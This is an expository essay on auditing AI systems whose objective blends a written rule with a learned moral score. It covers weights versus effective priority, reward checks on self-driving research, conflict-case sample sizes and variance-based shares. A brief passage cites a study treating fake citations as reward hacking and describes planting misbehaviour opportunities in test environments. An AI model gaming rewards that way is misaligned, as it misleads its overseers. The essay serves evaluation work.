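# How to Find Out Which Part of a Blended Moral Objective Drives an AI System's Decisions

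## Stated weights and effective priorities

Machine ethics is the part of AI research that deals with systems whose choices have moral consequences, such as a self-driving car that cannot avoid a collision or a chatbot asked for a weapon recipe. Designers have two basic ways to build moral considerations into such a system. They can write explicit rules, or they can train a model on human judgements and let it score new situations. Rules cover only the situations their writers thought of. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* that learning from people aligns a system with human habits, which are not necessarily ethical.

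Many designers therefore combine the two, and the idea is not new. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes a 2004 system by Anderson and colleagues that pursues whichever action has the highest weighted sum of duty satisfaction. The plainest combination of rules and learning is also a sum:

S(a) = w_R · R(a) + w_M · M(a)

Here a is an action available to the system. The rule component R(a) is −1 if the action breaks an explicitly written rule and 0 otherwise. The learned component M(a) is a number from a model trained on human moral judgements or preferences, where higher means morally better. The nominal weights w_R and w_M multiply the two components, and the system picks the action with the highest score S. A score of this form is a blended objective.

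People tend to read the weights in a blended objective as a statement of priorities. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a driving agent with a weight of 0.3 on a hand-written safety reward and 0.7 on a reward learned from human preferences, and they call the learned preferences "the dominant signal" based on those two numbers. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add a penalty for each broken norm to a bonus for praiseworthy acts without weighting either, because they consider the two equally important. (Their bonus comes from the designer's ratings and isn't learned, but the sum has the same form.) People also read weights this way outside AI. In *Ratings and rankings*, a study of composite indices such as the Human Development Index, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) describe experts who distribute 100 tokens among an index's variables, giving more to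 the variables they consider more important. Paruolo and colleagues then measured the variables' importance from the data and found that it hardly ever matched the weights.

### Ten choices with equal weights

To illustrate the gap, suppose a system faces ten decisions, each between an option A and an option B, and both weights are 0.5. Only the differences between the options affect the choice, so the table gives A's rule score minus B's (ΔR) and A's learned score minus B's (ΔM). ΔR is −1 if only A breaks the rule, +1 if only B does, and 0 if both or neither do. The score difference is 0.5·ΔR + 0.5·ΔM, and the system picks A when it is positive and B when it is negative.

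| Case | ΔR | ΔM | Score difference | Choice | Rule and learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | A | rule favours neither |
| 2 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.30 | B | rule favours neither |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | A | rule favours neither |
| 4 | 0 | −1.1 | −0.55 | B | rule favours neither |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | A | rule favours neither |
| 6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | A | both favour A |
| 7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.85 | B | both favour B |
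| 8 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.20 | B | conflict, rule prevails |
| 9 | −1 | 1.4 | 0.20 | A | conflict, learned score prevails |
| 10 | 1 | −1.6 | −0.30 | B | conflict, learned score prevails |

In cases 1 to 5 the rule does not separate the options, so the learned score alone decides. In cases 6 and 7 the two components favour the same option, so either alone would have chosen it. In the other three, the conflict cases, the components favour different options.

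In case 8, A breaks the rule and leads by 0.6 on the learned score. After weighting, that lead is worth 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 penalty for the violation, so the system follows the rule. In case 9, A breaks the rule with a lead of 1.4, which is worth 0.7 after weighting. That is more than the penalty, so the system picks A. In case 10, B breaks the rule with a lead of 1.6, and the system picks B. The system therefore breaks the rule in two of the three conflicts.

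Across the whole table, the option with the higher learned score wins nine of the ten decisions. The rule favours an option in five cases, and that option wins in three, but in two of those three the learned score favours it too. The weights are equal and the arithmetic is right, so nothing has malfunctioned. Whether cases 9 and 10 are errors depends on what the designer meant by "equal", which has at least four possible meanings.

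### Exchange rate, share and priority

The formula fixes only one of them, the exchange rate, which is how much learned score makes up for one rule violation. If A breaks the rule and B does not, A wins when w_M·ΔM is greater than w_R, or equivalently when ΔM is greater than w_R / w_M. When both weights are 0.5, the rate is 1, as stated. Paruolo and colleagues make the same point about indices, where the ratio of two weights is a rate of substitution, the amount by which one variable must rise to offset a one-unit fall in the other.

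A rate of substitution depends on units, and a learned moral score has no natural unit. If every learned score were multiplied by ten and the weights stayed the same, a tenth as much learned approval as before would offset a violation. The −1 for a broken rule is also a convention. Mbrice and colleagues include an optional third term in their reward, off by default, which subtracts 100 points for any swerve that hits a pedestrian. Its nominal weight is 1, close to the learned reward's 0.7, but the learned reward can only range from −3 to 3. After weighting, it can therefore favour one action over another by at most 4.2 points, too little to offset the penalty for such a swerve. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, use a similar method for agents that play text games. They subtract 10 from the value of any action that a learned model scores as too immoral,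 and they describe 10 as large enough to effectively ban those actions, though whether it is depends on the size of the other values in the sum.

A formula that contains no weights can also set implicit exchange rates. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) built Sparrow, a chatbot with 23 written rules. In its standard setting, Sparrow drafts eight candidate replies and scores each by multiplying two factors. The first is a learned preference score, scaled to between 0 and 1, where a reply of average appeal gets 0.5. The second is the geometric mean of the estimated probabilities that the reply follows each rule. A probability of zero on any rule makes the whole score zero, but the geometric mean greatly softens the penalty for a reply that is only very likely to break a rule. Suppose the mean runs over all 23 rules,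 and a reply is 99% likely to break one of them and certain to follow the rest. Its rule factor falls from 1 to about 0.82. That reply still outscores a reply of average appeal that is certain to follow every rule, provided raters would prefer it, rules aside, slightly more than 61% of the time.

The exchange rate depends only on the formula. The effective share is the fraction of the variation in the blended score that a component accounts for, so it also depends on the set of cases. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who averages three uncorrelated measures of staff performance with equal weights. If one measure has seven times the variance of each of the other two, it is 49 times as important as either of them, measured by squared correlation with the final index. In the ten-case table, the learned score has the larger share because it differs between the options in every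 case, while the rule component differs in only five.

Effective priority is which component prevails in the system's actual choices, especially when the two disagree. Neither the exchange rate nor the share determines it. Suppose both weights stay at 0.5 and the learned gaps in cases 8, 9 and 10 change. If the gaps are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the rule prevails in all three cases, and if they are 1.1, 1.4 and 1.6, it prevails in none. So a designer who knows the exact exchange rate still has to know what sort of conflicts the system will meet. The share is also a poor guide because it counts cases 1 to 5, in which the components don't disagree.

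There is some evidence of how uneven an even blend can be in practice. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, took agents trained purely to score points in text-based games and mixed their action probabilities with those of a classifier trained to recognise unethical acts:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

Both components are learned here, so neither is strictly a rule, but α serves as a nominal weight and 0.5 is the even setting. On a scale where random play scores 100 for ethical violations, the agents alone scored 162 over ten games and the classifiers alone scored 94.7. The even blend scored 100.1, about nine-tenths of the way to the classifiers' score. Game points fell from 29.7 to 15.6, about four-fifths of the way to the classifiers' 11.9. These are averages over agents that were each steered by a single attribute, such as deception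 or killing, so individual results will vary. An even mix of two probability distributions leans towards whichever is more sharply peaked, which may explain these results.

### Blending at decision time and blending in training

The discussion so far assumes a system that computes its blended score when it makes each choice, as the agents of Mujtaba and colleagues do. This is called decision-time blending. It is the easy case to audit, because an auditor can print both components for every option, change a weight and rerun the same decisions, or delete a component and see which decisions change.

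In training-time blending, the blended score is a reward. The training procedure adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a high reward, and the developers then deploy the model without the score. The driving agent of Mbrice and colleagues works this way. Its network takes 40 numbers that describe the scene and outputs a probability for each manoeuvre, and the car takes the most probable one. The network contains no R or M that an auditor could print. Changing a weight from 0.3 to 0.6 in the configuration file has no effect until someone retrains the network. An auditor who still has the reward functions can calculate the reward each choice would have earned in training, but this doesn't explain why the model made that choice. The auditor therefore has to retrain the model under other weights or infer its priorities from its behaviour.

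In its last sense, "weight" refers to what the trained model ends up doing. This can be only loosely linked to the written number, even when training works perfectly. In a toy game from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, an agent on its way to a goal finds garbage in its path. It can throw the garbage aside, possibly hitting another agent, or carry it to a bin and arrive later. The reward is progress towards the goal, with a fixed weight of 1, plus the moral reward times an adjustable weight. The game is small enough to work out the highest-reward behaviour at every weight. Up to a moral weight of 5.2, the agent does best by throwing the garbage without regard for the other agent. Between 5.2 and 7, it avoids hitting anyone but does not reliably use the bin. It behaves as the designers wanted only above 7. The moral term therefore has no effect on behaviour at a weight of 1, the "equal" setting,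 or even at 5.

Nobody can compute the best behaviour for a large language model, so the evidence comes from training runs. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) add a rule-based reward to the score of a learned helpfulness model, but only during training. Their main method fits the rule weights so that the total reward ranks a set of sample replies in the right order, rather than using the weights to declare priorities. For comparison, they also set weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal reply to −1 for one with forbidden content, and then trained again with all of those weights multiplied by ten.

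The tenfold increase affected three behaviours very unevenly. Among requests that the model should refuse outright, the share of refusals in the ideal style rose from 2.9% to 67.5%. The share of replies free of forbidden content rose much less, from 96.2% to 98.6%, and the share of harmless requests that the model did not wrongly refuse fell from 90.3% to 87.7%. (The appendix table seems to have the headings of these last two measures swapped, so the figures here follow the paper's discussion.) In a case like this, there is no single answer to how much weight the rules have in the model.

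Mbrice and colleagues' agent, trained with the 0.7 weight on human preferences, chose the casualty-minimising manoeuvre in only 42.5% of test scenes. It never swerved left, although that was correct in half of all the scenarios. Trained without the human feedback, it peaked at 90.3%. This is decent evidence that the learned component changed the agent's behaviour, but it does not show that the 0.7 weight made that component dominant, because there was no run at 0.5 or 0.2 to compare. The preferences also came from two raters, and the whole dataset had 200 scenarios.

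Some systems blend at both stages. Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow on the sum of a preference reward and a rule reward, each rescaled by its running mean and standard deviation. The trained model then generates the candidates for the product score described above. If training has already made rule-breaking drafts rare, the rule factor will hardly ever change which draft is selected, and an auditor who studied only that last step could wrongly conclude that the rules have little influence on the system's decisions.

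A single system can give a different result under each of the four meanings. Suppose the designer of the ten-case example used its blended score as a training reward. The exchange rate would be exactly 1, but the learned score would account for more of the variation and would prevail in two of the three conflicts. The trained model's priorities could differ from all of these. If most of its training decisions resembled cases 1 to 5, where the rule favours neither option, it would have had little occasion to learn the rule, and it might well pick A in case 8, where the formula picks B.

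## Turning stated weights into claims that can be tested

The statement "the rule counts for half" can't be shown false, because nobody has said which decisions would contradict it. In the ten-case example, the system broke the rule in two of three conflicts, and its designer could still reply that equal weights produce that result. To audit the system, an auditor has to replace the statement with claims that the system's decisions could contradict. Here are four candidates, with their results on the ten cases.

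| Claim | What would refute it | Result on the ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| The rule wins at least 95% of conflict cases | Too many conflicts in which the learned score prevails | The rule wins 1 of 3 |
| No gain in learned score below 1.5 justifies a violation | One violation chosen for a smaller gain | Case 9 refutes it, with a gain of 1.4 |
| Each component wins 40–60% of conflict cases | A win rate outside that range | 1 of 3 is outside, but three cases are too few to settle it |
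| In case 9, option B is better than option A | A higher blended score for A | The formula gives A the higher score |

The 40–60% claim is the most literal reading of "half". Few designers would want a rule against handing out weapon recipes, for example, to be overridden in half of the cases where it conflicts with another part of the objective. Just writing the claim down may therefore change their minds about the weights.

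The same formula can have different win rates on different test sets, but a limit on the learned gain doesn't depend on the test set. With decision-time blending and fixed weights, the limit is the exchange rate. That rate is 1 in the example, so the formula alone shows that a claimed limit of 1.5 is wrong. However, a limit doesn't cover larger gains. If the learned scores usually differ by 3, the rule can lose most of its conflicts even when a limit of 1.5 holds. A careful designer will therefore want to claim both a win rate and a limit.

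The designer also needs a way to arrive at the 1.5. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose asking people which of two invented outcomes they would prefer, and choosing each question so that the answer rules out about half of the weightings still possible. The questions stop when the remaining weightings lie within a tolerance set in advance. With two components, this is a bisection. The designer asks whether someone would accept one violation for a learned gain of 4, then for 2 if they say yes, then for 3 if they say no to 2. Since nobody has intuitions about a learned score of 3, the questions should show options that differ by that much. The paper covers the procedure and its mathematics but doesn't include a trial with people. The method also treats every answer as final, which is optimistic for moral trade-offs.

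Whatever the claim, the designer should write down the tolerance before seeing any results. Otherwise it's tempting to look at a win rate of 91% and decide that 90% was what everyone had in mind. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a good example in a different field, training models to design web pages. An automatic measure of page quality enters the reward only if it passes four tests:

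- It agrees with expert preferences on at least 85% of the pairs where its scores differ by more than noise.
- On at least 90% of test pairs, its score drops when someone damages one aspect of a page and recovers after the repair.
- It prefers a page built to fool it over a page that experts like on at most 20% of trap pairs.
- It agrees with itself at least 90% of the time across repeated runs.

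Measures that fail the tests stay out of the reward, and those that pass are retested whenever the expert pairs or the judges change. A priority claim can be written the same way, with its pass mark and the conditions for a retest.

### Checking the formula on paper

An auditor can test some claims without running the system, by inventing two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way and calculating which one the formula scores higher. Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed this check for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023). They applied it to self-driving cars, where the reward is usually a weighted sum of hand-written terms for things like progress, speed and collisions. None of these terms comes from human moral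 judgements, but the collision penalty is effectively a rule component, and its weight raises the same question of how much priority the rule has over the other terms.

The rewards over a whole drive add up to its return, written G. If people agree that drive A is worse than drive B, then G(A) should be lower than G(B), and a single pair that breaks this pattern exposes a flaw in the formula. In an example from Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress, then crashes and loses 1, so its return is 3. A parked car earns 0, so the formula ranks the crash above staying parked.

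A formula can pass this check and still accept far too much risk. To measure that, Knox and colleagues use indifference points. Take three outcomes, where A is the worst, B is in the middle and C is the best. There is some probability p at which getting B for certain is worth exactly as much as a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise:

G(B) = p·G(C) + (1−p)·G(A)

Solving for p gives (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A)). Suppose a crash (A) has a return of −50, staying parked (B) 0 and a successful drive (C) 10. These returns rank the outcomes correctly, but p is 50/60, or about 83%, so driving has a higher expected return than parking for any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in six. For a car that crashes on one trip in ten, driving has an expected return of 4, compared with 0 for parking.

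To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance per collision by multiplying the length of a successful trip by (p/(1−p) + 0.5). The 0.5 is there because they assume a crash happens halfway through a trip. In this example the result is 5.5 trip lengths, so on 10-kilometre trips the formula would favour driving over parking even for a car that crashes every 55 kilometres.

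The calculation also works for a rule and a learned score. In the ten-case formula, suppose an option leads a safe alternative by 0.3 on the learned score and has a probability q of breaking the rule. If the rule component averages over that uncertainty, the option's expected advantage is 0.5·0.3 − 0.5·q, which is positive whenever q is below 0.3. A designer who accepts an exchange rate of 1 may still object to taking a nearly 30% chance of a violation for a lead as small as the one in case 3.

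### What the check found in self-driving research

Knox and colleagues gathered 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving, including every one they found at the top robotics and machine learning venues and some from more specialised venues. They arbitrarily picked 10 as "focus papers" to study closely. Only one described its learning problem thoroughly, so they had to get the details of the other nine from the papers' authors. In the end, they could analyse all but one of the 10.

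Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return to a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. The other two ranked the pair correctly, but the crash rate at which they scored driving and parking equally was very high. Even the most cautious of the nine would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American 16–17-year-olds.

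The human benchmark is a rough estimate that multiplies the rate of police-reported crashes among 16–17-year-olds by 37 to account for alcohol. One of the seven failures comes from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world standards. Their calculation also ignores discounting, the usual practice of giving later rewards less weight during training. But the gap is 2,000-fold, so no plausible correction to the benchmark would change the conclusion.

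A drive that reaches its destination usually has a higher return than either, so training still pushes towards fewer crashes, and these results don't mean that the cars would crash on purpose. The ranking matters when a safe, successful drive isn't possible. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes such a case, in which an obstacle blocks the road and the penalties for not making progress add up until they exceed the penalty for crashing into it. An auditor should look for conflicts of this kind, in which following the rule means giving up almost everything else the formula rewards.

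Researchers keep collision penalties low because, under a heavy penalty, a beginner that crashes constantly will correctly learn that it shouldn't drive at all, and it will stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that a better starting policy, or extra training rewards kept explicitly separate from the real ones, can get around this. They also argue that the right penalty for learning depends on how well the car currently drives, whereas the statement of what people want shouldn't change with the car's skill. So they suggest fixing the true penalty at a level that reflects acceptable real-world risk, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the car improves. I think this is right in principle, but the paper doesn't test it and lists an empirical demonstration as future work.

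Later papers have repeated the diagnosis more often than they have recomputed the numbers. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the reward functions they reviewed add their terms together, which gives no term priority over another, and that hand-set collision penalties are often hard to interpret. They found only one validation method, the manual checks from Knox and colleagues, and consider it impractical in complex domains.

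The paper check takes a few minutes on newer reward functions, and the results are not reassuring. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated cars +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision, and lets the drive continue after a collision. A car that hits another once and still arrives therefore gets 0.25, while one that never moves gets 0. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) includes terminal values of +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. These values don't distinguish running off the road from running into a cyclist. If a parked car gets 0 and every trip ends in either arriving or hitting a pedestrian, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked when the car arrives on more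 than three trips in eight. Speed and progress terms would shift these figures somewhat. Safe reinforcement learning methods also commonly limit a separate measure of risk, so the check applies only to the reward.

Some formulas have no single set of weights to check. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), each simulated driver gets its own randomly drawn penalties for collisions and red lights, and the model receives those numbers as inputs. A claim about what such a model prioritizes has to specify the penalties the model will receive in use.

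*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turned the pass-or-fail ordering check into a graded score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks the two options in each of a list of pairs. The score is the number of pairs the formula ranks the same way minus the number it ranks the opposite way, divided by the total, with a correction for ties. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the designer of the ten-case example wanted the rule to take priority in every conflict and agreed with the formula elsewhere. The formula matches on eight cases and fails on two of the three conflicts, so it scores 0.6 overall but −0.33 on the conflicts alone. An auditor should therefore calculate the coefficient separately for conflict cases.

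Modest evidence suggests that such a score helps people choose weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing. Agents trained on weights from the six who saw the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. Both groups could see the returns for every pair, so the difference came from the summary score. The standard error is about 20 percentage points in each group, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

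### What to log

Paper checks use invented outcomes, but an auditor can only get real learned scores by running the learned component. For decision-time blending, the log needs one row for every option in every decision, including the options that the system rejected. Case 8 might look like this:

| Option | Raw R | Raw M | Weighted R | Weighted M | Total | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.9 | −0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | no |
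| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | yes |

A reader who had only the row for B would see an option that broke no rule and had a middling score, but would not know that the rule had won a conflict. Leaving out the rejected options' rows also hides cases where the rule lost. In case 9, the chosen option's row shows a violation, but only the rejected option's row shows that a compliant alternative existed.

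The weighted values show what went into the sum, and the raw values show whether the learned model's scale has drifted since someone chose the weights. The log should also record any processing between the raw and weighted values. Knox gives the example of a penalty of −1,000,000 for a collision next to a reward of +1 for reaching the goal. If the training code clips every reward to between −1 and 1, as some code does, the penalty and the reward become equal in size, and the paper check has to use the clipped numbers. The log should also record the learned model's version, because retraining the model can reverse decisions even if the weights stay the same.

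When objectives are blended during training, developers can log each component of the reward for every sampled output. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends saving the full record of each attempt with its separate rewards and flags for suspicious behaviour, partly because developers can use old logs to answer new questions without new training runs. The total reward can hide which component is improving. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), the researchers added a reward for correct formatting to a reward for code that works. The total rose mostly through the formatting term, which was already near its maximum, while the reward for working code stayed relatively flat.

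### How many conflict cases an audit needs

Once the log includes every option, an auditor can count conflicts. With more than two options, a decision is a conflict case when no option has both the best rule score and the best learned score. The conflict rate is the share of decisions that are conflict cases. It is 30% in the ten-case example and probably much lower in most deployed systems. It depends on the situations users bring and the options the system generates, such as Sparrow's candidate replies.

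When conflicts are rare, the overall compliance rate is misleading. If 2% of decisions are conflicts and the system commits a violation in every one of them, it avoids violations in about 98% of its decisions, provided a compliant option is always available. The claim therefore has to be about conflicts, and the test has to include enough of them to check it.

Engineers use a formula for this when they test the reliability of components. If the true failure rate is 5%, the probability that n independent cases show no failure is 0.95 to the power n, which falls below 5% at n = 59. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gives the general formula as n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence and R is the required success rate, and gives the same result of 59 when both are 95%. So if the rule wins 59 conflicts out of 59, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that it loses fewer than 5% of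 such conflicts.

Stricter tolerances quickly require many more tests. The documentation for the Python library reliability gives 2,995 failure-free tests as the number needed to show a 99.9% success rate at the same confidence. Refuting a claim takes far fewer. If the rule won 95% of conflicts, it would have less than a 1% chance of losing two or more out of three, as in the ten-case example.

The formula covers only runs without a failure. Accendo Reliability, an engineering site, warns that the calculation no longer applies after a failure and that lowering the confidence level afterwards is bad practice. An auditor who wants to allow one failure must decide that beforehand and use 93 cases. Allowing one is worth considering because the 59-case test is strict. A system that loses only 2% of its conflicts satisfies the 95% claim, yet it would pass the test only about 30% of the time.

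The cases also have to be independent, a requirement that *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) includes in its definition of the test. Fifty-nine rewordings of one request for a weapon recipe are much closer to one independent case than to 59.

If 2% of ordinary cases are conflicts, an auditor who draws cases at random needs about 2,950 to expect 59 conflicts. That sample has only about a 50% chance of containing at least 59, and raising the chance to 95% takes roughly 3,600 cases. The 99.9% tolerance requires about 150,000. So unless running and checking cases takes almost no time or money, the auditor has to seek out conflicts or construct them.

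### Finding and constructing conflicts

To find conflicts, the auditor can run the two components over a large pool of real situations and keep those in which they favour different options. This takes little work when a program can score the rule, and the situations are real, but it finds only the conflicts in the pool. To construct a conflict, the auditor can take an ordinary case and change one thing, such as making the rule-breaking option more appealing until the learned score favours it. For driving, Abouelazm and colleagues suggest starting from software that already generates dangerous traffic scenarios.

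An advantage of constructed cases is that the auditor can often know exactly what counts as a violation. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) contrasts planting opportunities for misbehaviour in a test environment, where a program can verify whether the system took them, with inspecting outputs afterwards, which has an error rate. Those errors increase the number of cases the auditor needs. If a checker misses one violation in ten, the auditor needs 66 clean results for 95% confidence instead of 59. But planting isn't always possible. The fake-citations study itself had to rely on an audit, because checking whether a cited paper exists means searching the published literature.

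Constructed cases are less realistic mainly because whoever builds them also chooses the learned gaps, and so largely chooses the win rate. Suppose an auditor of the ten-case formula builds 30 conflicts with gaps below the exchange rate of 1 and 29 with gaps above it. The rule wins 51% of them. If 90% of the conflicts in real use have gaps below 1, the rule would win about 90% there. So the auditor should report results separately for each range of gaps, then weight them by how often each range occurs in a random sample of real decisions. This sample can be much smaller than 2,950 if it only needs to give a rough picture of the gaps, though at a 2% conflict rate even 1,000 decisions yield only about 20 conflicts.

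Invented situations can also be unlike anything in the learned component's training data, so its scores for them may be close to arbitrary. If the rule outweighs an arbitrary score, that is only weak evidence that it would outweigh a confident one. Having people review a sample of the invented cases and discard those where the learned score makes no sense to them removes the worst cases.

Even a good test set can stop being informative after the system changes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves this for reward models, the learned scores used in training. It constructs four situations that differ only in the reference policy, roughly the behaviour that training starts from. In all four, a correction to the reward model gets identical results on a fixed set of audit data, by any measure in a broad class that includes ranking accuracy and win rates. But the correction improves the trained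 behaviour in some situations and worsens it in others. A designer who uses the conflict set to adjust a blended reward and then retrains should therefore collect new conflicts from the retrained system before testing the claim again.

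## Measuring each component's share of the score

An auditor can also use a log of both components for every option to calculate each component's effective share, which the weights don't show. Suppose someone multiplies every learned score in the ten-case example by ten and cuts its weight from 0.5 to 0.05. Every blended score and every decision stays the same. The weights still give the correct rate of substitution, since 10 points of the rescaled score count as much as 1 point did before. But if the weights measured importance, the rule would now be ten times as important as the learned score, even though the system behaves exactly as before.

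### Effective weights

Stanley and Wang proposed a better measure in 1968 in psychometrics, the study of mental tests. It starts from the variance of the score, which is the average squared distance from its mean. The variance of S is also the covariance of S with itself, and since S is a sum of two weighted components, that covariance splits in two:

var(S) = cov(w_R·R, S) + cov(w_M·M, S)

Dividing by var(S) gives the effective weights, which always add up to 1:

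effective weight of the rule = cov(w_R·R, S) / var(S)

The numerator equals w_R²·var(R) + w_R·w_M·cov(R, M), so a component's effective weight depends on its nominal weight, how much it varies, and whether it tends to move with the other component. Because the variance term squares the nominal weight, effective weights can differ from nominal ones even when the two components vary equally and don't correlate. In that case, nominal weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give effective weights of 0.69 and 0.31, and nonzero nominal weights match the effective ones only when they are equal.

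The term w_R·w_M·cov(R, M) appears in both components' totals, so each component gets half of the overlap. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) gives a justification for this equal split. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players by averaging what each player adds over every order in which they could join. If the components are the players and the variance of the sum is the payoff, each component's Shapley value equals its covariance with the sum. The proof does not depend on the shape of the distributions.

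### The calculation on the ten cases

The formula needs one change before it fits the score differences in the ten-case table, because which option carries the label A is arbitrary. Swapping the labels in one case flips the sign of every difference in it. Ordinary covariances subtract the mean first, and the mean changes when the labels do. The fix is to leave the mean alone and average the products directly. With D as the score difference,

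share of the rule = mean(w_R·ΔR·D) / mean(D²)

and the learned score's share has w_M·ΔM in place of w_R·ΔR. A swap of labels flips both factors in each product, so the products stay the same. With both weights at 0.5, the ten cases give:

| Case | Weighted rule difference | Weighted learned difference | D | Rule × D | Learned × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |
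| 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.55 | 0 | 0.3025 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.3500 | 0.1400 |
| 7 | −0.50 | −0.35 | −0.85 | 0.4250 | 0.2975 |
| 8 | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.1000 | −0.0600 |
| 9 | −0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.1000 | 0.1400 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.80 | −0.30 | −0.1500 | 0.2400 |
| Total | | | | 0.6250 | 1.3950 |

The two totals add up to 2.02, so the rule's share is 0.625 / 2.02, or 31%, and the learned score's share is 69%.

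With centred covariances, the rule's share depends on how the options are labelled. It would have been 30% with these labels, but it is 86% if A is always the option the system chose, which is a natural way to write a log. The cases, weights and decisions are the same under both labellings.

The rule's 31% share is the Shapley average of 62% and zero. The squares of the weighted rule differences add up to 1.25, which is 62% of the blend's 2.02. The squares of the weighted learned differences add up to 2.02, which happens to equal the blend's total. So the rule accounts for 62% of the variation if it is added first and none if it is added second. An auditor who reports only the 31% hides how much the two components offset each other.

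### When a share is negative

Paruolo and colleagues object that effective weights can be negative, so they can't be shares of the variance. In a conflict case, the two weighted differences have opposite signs, and D takes the sign of the one with the larger magnitude. Multiplying each weighted difference by D therefore gives a positive product for that component and a negative product for the other. On cases 8, 9 and 10 alone, the rule's products add up to −0.15 and the learned score's to 0.32, for a total of 0.17. The rule's "share" is then −88% and the learned score's is 188%.

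Those numbers don't suit a pie chart, but an auditor can still use them. A negative share means that the component is outweighed overall when the components conflict, by size if not by number of cases. With nominal weights of 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the rule's share over all ten cases would be about −2%, even though the formula still penalizes violations. The objection to the word "share" is right, though, and it matters most for conflict cases, where an auditor would most want a proper fraction.

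### The correlation ratio

Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure that Karl Pearson introduced in 1905, the correlation ratio. Researchers in sensitivity analysis, who study how a model's inputs affect its output, call it the first-order sensitivity index. It is the fraction by which the variance of S would fall, on average, if someone could hold one component fixed:

correlation ratio of R = var(E[S | R]) / var(S)

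E[S | R] is the average blended score S among cases with a given rule score R. To estimate a component's share of the variance in S, an auditor plots S against the component, fits a smooth curve, and divides the variance of the curve's height across the cases by the variance of S. If the curve is a straight line, the result is the squared correlation between the component and S.

The curve can bend even though S is a plain sum. For example, if most rule-breaking options are among those with the highest learned scores, the penalty will flatten the top of the curve for the learned score. The effective weight would miss this bend because it uses only covariances. The correlation ratio is also never negative, and it assumes little more than that the variances exist.

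But it needs enough data to fit a curve. One of the indices that Paruolo and colleagues studied covers about 50 African countries, and the ratio for its pillar on participation and human rights ranged from 0.43 to 1.00 depending on how much they smoothed the curve. The ratios also don't add up to 1. In the ten cases, the rule's ratio is 15% and the learned score's is 48%, the latter from a straight-line fit. Both figures count each pair in both directions so that the averages are zero. On the three conflict cases the rule's ratio is 18%, but the ratio doesn't show that the option the rule favours usually scores lower.

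Among the dean's three equally weighted, uncorrelated measures, publications have seven times the variance of either teaching or administrative work, and their correlation ratio is 0.778. Paruolo and colleagues report a 49-fold difference in importance, based on a printed ratio of 0.016 for each of the other two measures, which seems to be an error. Their own formula for uncorrelated variables gives 1/9, or 0.111, which makes the three ratios add up to 1, as they say the ratios of uncorrelated variables must. With that value, publications are seven times as important as either of the other measures, despite the equal weights.

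The dean could then standardise the measures so that all three have the same variance, but their influence on the score can still differ. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and publications correlate with neither, the correlation ratio is 0.227 for publications and 0.657 for each of the others. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a faculty member complaining that research has become dispensable. The effective weights are closer, at 0.227 for publications and 0.386 for each of the others, because the correlation ratio for teaching includes much of what administration contributes.

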